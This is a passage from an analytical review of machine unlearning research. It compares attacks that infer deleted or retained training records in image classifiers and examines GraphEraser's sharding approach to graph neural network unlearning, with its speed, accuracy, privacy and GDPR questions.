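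### SISA and large batches of deletions

Fu and colleagues also ran the 2021 attack, which they call U-Leak, as a baseline for their own. They kept its features but trained its attack classifier to sort records into the three groups. They targeted ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. In the table, the overall score is the percentage of records that the attack sorted correctly. The score for deleted records is an F1 score, which falls when the attack misses deleted records or wrongly labels other records as deleted.

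| Dataset | Unlearning method | U-Leak, overall | Fu and colleagues, overall | U-Leak, deleted records | Fu and colleagues, deleted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Retraining from scratch | 62.1 | 80.0 | 61.4 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SISA | 78.4 | 82.3 | 69.8 | 85.5 |
| CINIC-10 | Retraining from scratch | 51.1 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 55.3 |
| CINIC-10 | SISA | 55.2 | 59.0 | 39.8 | 63.7 |
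| TinyImageNet | Retraining from scratch | 86.4 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 91.2 |
| TinyImageNet | SISA | 80.9 | 95.6 | 84.8 | 96.5 |

The newer attack does better with less information, using only the probability that each model assigns to the record's correct label. It takes these two probabilities either as a pair or as their difference and sum. The difference helps identify deleted records, and the sum helps separate records used in training from those that were not. The other 99 probabilities in a CIFAR-100 posterior mostly add noise.

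Chen and colleagues found that SISA weakened their attack, and recommended it partly for that reason. Newer results don't show a consistent benefit. Fu and colleagues' attack identified deleted records better under SISA than under full retraining on all three datasets, while U-Leak's results were mixed. The studies aren't directly comparable, since the earlier one measured AUC on a two-way task with simple models of check-in data. Still, an owner of a large image network can't assume that SISA will hide deletions.

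The studies' results also differ on how deleting more records at once affects the attacks. The 2021 attack grew weaker as the number of records deleted together increased. Fu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger as they raised the deleted share of the training data from 0.1% to 40%, perhaps because larger deletions change the model's predictions more. However, their score covers deleted, retained and never-used records, so part of the rise may come from the last two groups.

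### People who did not ask for deletion

Chen and colleagues had found only a small risk to retained records. Later studies found a larger one.

Hayes and colleagues reported that two leading approximate methods made more than half of the retained images easier to identify, and that a third did so for nearly 70%. Many such methods train the model further on the retained records, which can make it overfit to them.

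Fu and colleagues found a similar effect even with full retraining. On CIFAR-100, an existing single-model attack recognised 82.0% of retained images as training data before the deletion and 92.7% afterwards. Their own attack, with access to both models, recognised 95.7%. These percentages don't count false alarms, so an attack that labelled every image as training data would score 100%. The F1 score also counts false alarms. It was 80.8 for retained images in the same setting, which is better evidence that the risk is real.

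In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) infer which records remain in the training data after a deletion. The model has memorised these retained records, so its confidence in them barely changes, while its confidence in records it was not trained on changes more. An unusually small change therefore suggests that a record was retained. The attack subtracts the original model's confidence in the correct label from the unlearned model's, and compares the result with the typical changes for retained and unseen records in shadow models. They report that it works across several datasets and types of network.

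The size of the deletion may explain much of the difference from the 2021 results. Chen and colleagues removed one record from a training set of 5,000. Xue and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example in which the owner removes 5% of the training data, which changes the predictions for unseen records far more.

### Can an outsider really see both versions?

The main objection to the two-model attack is that an owner normally replaces the original model immediately. Zheng, Chen and colleagues argue in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) that outsiders can therefore rarely compare the two versions. Naderloui and colleagues also think it is more realistic to assume that an attacker sees only the unlearned model. However, Zheng, Chen and colleagues wrongly state that the 2021 attack needs the original model's parameters, when it needs only posteriors.

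Chen and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that replacing a model doesn't erase the answers its customers have saved. Xue and colleagues add that people who request deletion have a good reason to query both versions, which is to check that the owner complied. If the owner published the original model for download, anyone with a copy can keep querying it.

Fu and colleagues also cite commercial AI platforms that keep earlier versions of a model. This is weaker support, because an owner can keep old versions without letting outsiders query them.

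The objection rules out many casual attackers, such as someone who becomes curious about a person only after the deletion, but it does not rule out regular users of a service. A lender that runs its customer list through an outside scoring service every month would already have answers from before the deletion, even if it had never planned an attack.

Whether an attacker needs the original model depends on the unlearning method. An attacker who never saw the original model learns nothing about a deleted record after exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning can leave traces, and both Hayes and colleagues and Naderloui and colleagues identified deleted records using only the unlearned model. Zheng and colleagues also attack only the unlearned model, to work out which class of data the owner removed entirely. In a face-recognition system, where each class may be one person, that could reveal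 who asked for deletion.

### How later papers describe the 2021 attack

Later researchers generally treat the 2021 paper as the start of this line of work. Bertran and colleagues credit it with first outlining the privacy risks of machine unlearning, and Zheng and colleagues say much the same. Fu and colleagues chose its attack as a baseline because they knew of no other that aimed to expose deleted records rather than test how well an unlearning method works.

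Some descriptions of the attack are inaccurate. For example, Bertran and colleagues write that it becomes more effective as models become more complex, but in the 2021 results on tabular data, a logistic regression trained on the New York check-ins leaked far more than a neural network, even though it is the simpler model.

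## How can a model trained on a network forget one person?

Deleting one row of census data leaves the other rows unchanged, but a person's data in a social network include links to other people. A model trained on the network also uses each person's profile to make predictions about their friends. In *Graph Unlearning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced GraphEraser to handle such deletions. Like SISA, it retrains only the shard that held the deleted record, but it tries to keep connected or similar people in the same shard. The researchers report that it handles a single deletion up to 36 times faster than retraining from scratch, often with some loss of prediction quality.

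### Why random shards don't work

A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that learns from items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. In a social network, each node is a person with features such as age and interests, and each edge is a friendship.

The model starts with each node's features. At every step, it combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, using parameters learned in training. The result is the node's embedding, a list of numbers that describes the node and its surroundings. After two steps, a person's embedding also reflects friends of friends.

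Suppose one feature measures interest in cycling from 0 to 1. Dana's value is 0.2, and her three friends' values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A simple GNN that gives equal weight to Dana's value and her friends' average computes (0.2 + 0.8)/2, or 0.5. Without the friends, it would use only Dana's 0.2.

SISA's random split cuts most of these links. With 20 shards, two linked nodes land in the same shard only about one time in 20. Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers, has 5,429 citation links. If 80% of the papers are used for training, about 3,500 of those links connect two training papers. Splitting the training papers randomly into 20 shards would keep only about 170 of these links, or eight or nine in a shard of 108 papers.

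Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of request. In node unlearning, Dana leaves the social network, and the owner must remove her profile and all her friendships from the training data and the model. In edge unlearning, Dana stays but wants to hide her friendship with Ben, so the owner removes that one link and keeps both profiles.

### Choosing the shards

Standard methods for finding groups in a network produce very uneven shards. Label propagation, for example, split Cora's 2,166 training papers into groups of 2 to 113. Clustering the papers by their embeddings gave shards of about 23 to 222 papers, or 1.05% to 10.24% of the nodes. Chen and colleagues warn that sharding would save little time when the deleted node is in the largest shard. That seems overstated for a group of 113, which is only 5% of the training data. Groups of two or three papers are probably a bigger problem, because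 they are too small to train a useful model.

GraphEraser therefore caps each shard at the number of nodes divided by the number of shards, rounded up. For Cora, 2,166 divided by 20 is 108.3, so no shard can hold more than 109 papers.

The owner can fill the shards in two ways. One, balanced label propagation (BLPA), uses only the links. It first assigns every node to a random shard, then counts how many neighbours each node has in each shard. If Dana has five friends in shard 3 and two in shard 7, moving her to shard 3 has priority 5 and moving her to shard 7 has priority 2. The algorithm makes the highest-priority moves first, as long as the destination has room, and repeats the counting and moving for up to 30 rounds. Chen and colleagues could not prove that nodes always stop moving, but on all five of their datasets almost none were still moving by the end.

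Balanced embedding k-means (BEKM) uses both links and features. A GNN the owner has already trained gives each node an embedding of 32 numbers. The algorithm picks a random centre for each shard and measures the distance from every node to every centre. It assigns the closest pairs first, skipping full shards, then moves each centre to the average of its nodes and repeats the measuring and assigning.

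### Combining the models and deleting a person

The owner trains one GNN on each shard. To classify a person, the owner sends that person's features and those of their neighbours to every shard model, then combines the posteriors using learned weights. Training chooses the weights αᵢ that minimise the average prediction error

L(Σ αᵢFᵢ(w), y)

over a sample of training nodes, plus a penalty meant to reduce overfitting. Here Fᵢ(w) is the posterior that shard model i returns for node w, y is the correct class, and L measures the error. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. If three shard models give a class the probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, a plain average is 0.60. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the result is 0.72.

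When Dana asks for deletion, the owner removes her node and its links from her shard and retrains that shard's model. If Dana was in the sample used to learn the weights, the owner must also relearn the weights, which took between 1.3 and 33 seconds in the experiments. Chen and colleagues recommend a sample of 10% of the nodes or 1,000 nodes, whichever is smaller, so that relearning is needed less often.

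### Speed and prediction quality

The experiments used five datasets. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed link papers that cite each other. CS and Physics link researchers who have written a paper together, so only these two have people as nodes. The models predict the research field of each paper or researcher.

Chen and colleagues tested four types of GNN, which differ mainly in how they combine information from a node's neighbours. GIN adds up the neighbours' values, and SAGE averages them. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, while GCN scales each neighbour's contribution according to how many links the node and that neighbour each have.

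To measure speed, the researchers picked 100 random nodes, timed how long it took to retrain each node's shard, and averaged the results. According to the abstract, this ranged from 2.06 times faster than retraining from scratch on a small dataset to 35.94 times faster on a large one. The results section gives 4.16 for Cora, 3.08 for Citeseer, 5.40 for Pubmed, 19.25 for CS and 35.9 for Physics, so it is unclear where the 2.06 comes from. Large networks benefit more because they take longer to retrain and the owner can divide them into more shards (100 for Physics, compared with 20 for Cora). Creating the shards took up to 40 seconds with BLPA and up to 480 seconds with BEKM, but the owner does this only once.

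The next table compares prediction quality, measured by F1 score. It uses the version of GraphEraser that the authors recommend for each model (BLPA for GCN and BEKM for the others). The last column shows a multilayer perceptron trained on the features without any links.

| Dataset | GNN | Random shards | GraphEraser | Retraining from scratch | No links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 0.509 | 0.676 | 0.739 | 0.657 |
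| Cora | GIN | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.493 | 0.587 |
| Pubmed | SAGE | 0.857 | 0.862 | 0.874 | 0.868 |
| CS | SAGE | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.927 |
| Physics | GCN | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Physics | GAT | 0.920 | 0.925 | 0.955 | 0.950 |

The abstract's claim of an F1 score "up to 62.5% higher" than with random shards comes from Citeseer with GCN, where the score rose from 0.277 to 0.450. GCN was a poor choice for that dataset, since the model without links scored 0.587. Another table in the paper lists GraphEraser's score as 0.516 in what appears to be the same setting.

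The abstract also reports a gain of up to 112% from the learned weights. That figure comes from Cora with GCN, where a majority vote among the shard models scored 0.319 and the learned weights scored 0.676. Majority voting is a weak baseline because it ignores how confident each model is. Simple averaging scored 0.590, so the gain over averaging was about 15%.

Models retrained from scratch usually predicted better than GraphEraser, by a large margin for GCN on Physics (0.947 against 0.858). GraphEraser did better in a few cases, such as GIN on Cora. Chen and colleagues suggest that splitting the data removes some noise and that combining several models helps.

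On Pubmed, CS and Physics, random shards often did nearly as well as GraphEraser, except with GCN. The authors explain that links add little in these datasets, and advise owners to compare a GNN with a model that ignores links before choosing a method. An owner might even drop the links altogether, since the model without links matched or beat every GraphEraser score on these three datasets, and ordinary SISA works on such a model. However, that model was trained on all the data at once, so sharding might lower its scores.

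### Can an attacker still detect the deletion?

Chen and colleagues ran their own two-model attack on GraphEraser. In one test, the owner deleted a node and retrained its shard's model. In the other, the owner split the remaining network again and retrained every shard model. The attack's AUC was between 0.509 and 0.520 in the first test and between 0.508 and 0.517 in the second, so keeping the old split gave this attack almost no extra information.

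It is less certain that GraphEraser hides deletions in general. Both tests used shards, and Chen and colleagues did not try the attack on a single GNN retrained from scratch, so the low scores could mean that the attack works poorly on GNNs. The attack also uses only the deleted person's own posteriors. Deleting Dana can change the predictions for her friends too, and they acknowledge that an attacker with both models might use friendships to infer that her data was in the training set.

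Later work suggests that unlearning may not fully hide deleted links. In *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct these links using only the unlearned model's outputs and partial knowledge of the network. They found that the model's confidence drops sharply for nodes next to a deleted link, and their attack used this drop to outperform existing attacks on four datasets.

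Good predictions after a deletion don't prove that the owner removed a link, either. *Lethe* (2026) notes that deleting links barely changes accuracy when the nodes' features are informative, so it uses attacks to check whether the deleted links can still be detected. Other researchers compare the model before and after unlearning, as in the two-model attack. For example, *Graph Unlearning via Embedding Reconstruction* (2025) looks for the nodes whose embeddings changed most, and reports that this attack did little better than guessing against its own method.

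### Must the owner redo the split?

GraphEraser keeps the old shards after a deletion, even though Dana's friendships may have affected which shards other people were placed in. SISA avoids this problem because its random split doesn't depend on anyone's data. Chen and colleagues therefore call GraphEraser approximate. Their description is more accurate than that of some later papers, including *GraphToxin* (2025), which class it as exact.

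Chen and colleagues argue that the law doesn't require a new split. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and they count the split as earlier processing. They compare keeping the split to removing a search result on request without recalculating the search engine's rankings. They admit that the law is open to other interpretations.

The argument from Article 7 is weak. Even if an owner created the shards lawfully, Article 17 may require them to erase what remains of Dana's data in them. The conclusion could still be right under the EDPB's test for anonymous models, because the way other people's data is divided among the shards probably reveals very little about Dana.

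Their other argument is that the two-model attack is "orthogonal" to their work. They say unlearning is meant to comply with laws such as the GDPR, and an owner does so by training the model without the deleted record. It is reasonable to separate removing data from hiding the removal, but a person who requests deletion usually wants both. GraphEraser also doesn't fully meet the authors' own standard, because the owner used the deleted record to choose the shards. They suggest adding the defences from their earlier paper but did not test them on GraphEraser.

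Chen and colleagues also concede that GraphEraser can't guarantee a result close to retraining from scratch when people request deletion because of what the model predicts. For example, a social network might recommend something embarrassing to a group of users, who then ask to leave. Earlier theoretical work had shown that SISA and similar methods have the same limitation, because the original model has then influenced who remains in the training data. Chen and colleagues say that the guarantee does hold when requests are independent of the model's outputs, but this is hard to reconcile with a split that depends on the deleted data.

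### Many deletions at once

GraphEraser became a standard baseline for later methods, and *Stable Multimodal Graph Unlearning via Feature-Dimension Aware Quantile Selection* (2026) still includes both versions. Some of these comparisons found it slower than retraining from scratch. Yang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Erase then Rectify*, deleted 5% of the nodes at once and measured these times in seconds for GCN:

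| Network | Retraining from scratch | GraphEraser, BLPA | GraphEraser, BEKM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Citeseer | 14.1 | 13.0 | 12.7 |
| PubMed | 39.1 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| CS | 285.8 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| Physics | 856.7 | 142.8 | 152.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 152 | 1,323 | 1,290 |

The original experiments timed single deletions, each of which affects only one shard. With 20 equal shards, m random deletions affect an expected 1 − (19/20)ᵐ of the shards, which is about 40% for 10 deletions and 92% for 50. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 5% of Cora's training nodes is about 120 papers, enough to affect practically all of 20 shards. The owner then has to retrain 20 small models and possibly relearn their weights, which can take longer than training one model.

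Real deletion requests may be less scattered. If a group of friends leaves together, BLPA has probably placed many of them in the same shard, so the owner has fewer models to retrain.

In *Community-Centric Graph Unlearning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues deleted only 0.5% of the nodes at a time and found GraphEraser much faster than retraining. On Cora, where each batch was about 14 papers, GraphEraser took 10.8 seconds and retraining took 130.2. On Reddit, which has 232,965 nodes, GraphEraser took 3,128 seconds and retraining took 13,056. Each Reddit batch contained about 1,165 nodes, enough to reach almost every shard even if there were 100. The number of affected shards therefore can't fully explain when GraphEraser is slower. The size of the network, the hardware and the way the owner trains the shard models probably matter too.

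Setting up GraphEraser on Reddit took 17 hours, compared with less than four for an ordinary model. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, an owner would have to process five batches of deletions before saving any time overall. GraphEraser's predictions were also worse than those of a model retrained from scratch. With SAGE, the F1 score on Reddit was 0.579 for GraphEraser, 0.590 for random shards and 0.944 for retraining.

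In *OpenGU*, Fan, Ai and colleagues (2025) compared 16 graph unlearning methods under the same conditions, deleting 10% of the nodes or links. GraphEraser completed all nine node-classification tasks, while several newer methods ran out of memory or time on large networks. On Cora, its F1 score was 81.1%, compared with 89.3% for the best method. It did worse at predicting missing links, with an AUC of 0.67 on Cora against 0.85 for GIF, which estimates how a deletion would change the parameters and adjusts them directly. Fan and colleagues attribute GraphEraser's weaker link prediction to the links that sharding cuts. They also found that its BEKM version protected deleted nodes relatively poorly against membership inference on Citeseer.

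Privacy results for other kinds of network are harder to interpret. In *Certified Signed Graph Unlearning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested networks in which people mark others as trusted or distrusted, and deleted 2.5% of the links. On Epinions, a consumer review site, a membership inference attack on one type of GNN had an AUC of 0.718 after GraphEraser and 0.426 after retraining from scratch. For another type of GNN, the scores were 0.354 and 0.532. Zhao and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but an attacker who knows the AUC is 0.354 can reverse every guess and reach 0.646. In both cases, therefore, GraphEraser exposed deleted links more than retraining did.

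More recent methods are designed for large deletions. *CUNO* (2026) removes 20% of the data in less than half the time it takes to retrain from scratch. Some methods that adjust the parameters in one step are faster, but forget the deleted data less thoroughly. Some deletions are also harder than others. *Re-understanding Graph Unlearning through Memorization* (2026) tests easy, random and hard cases separately, and finds that methods that treat every request alike do worst on the hard ones.
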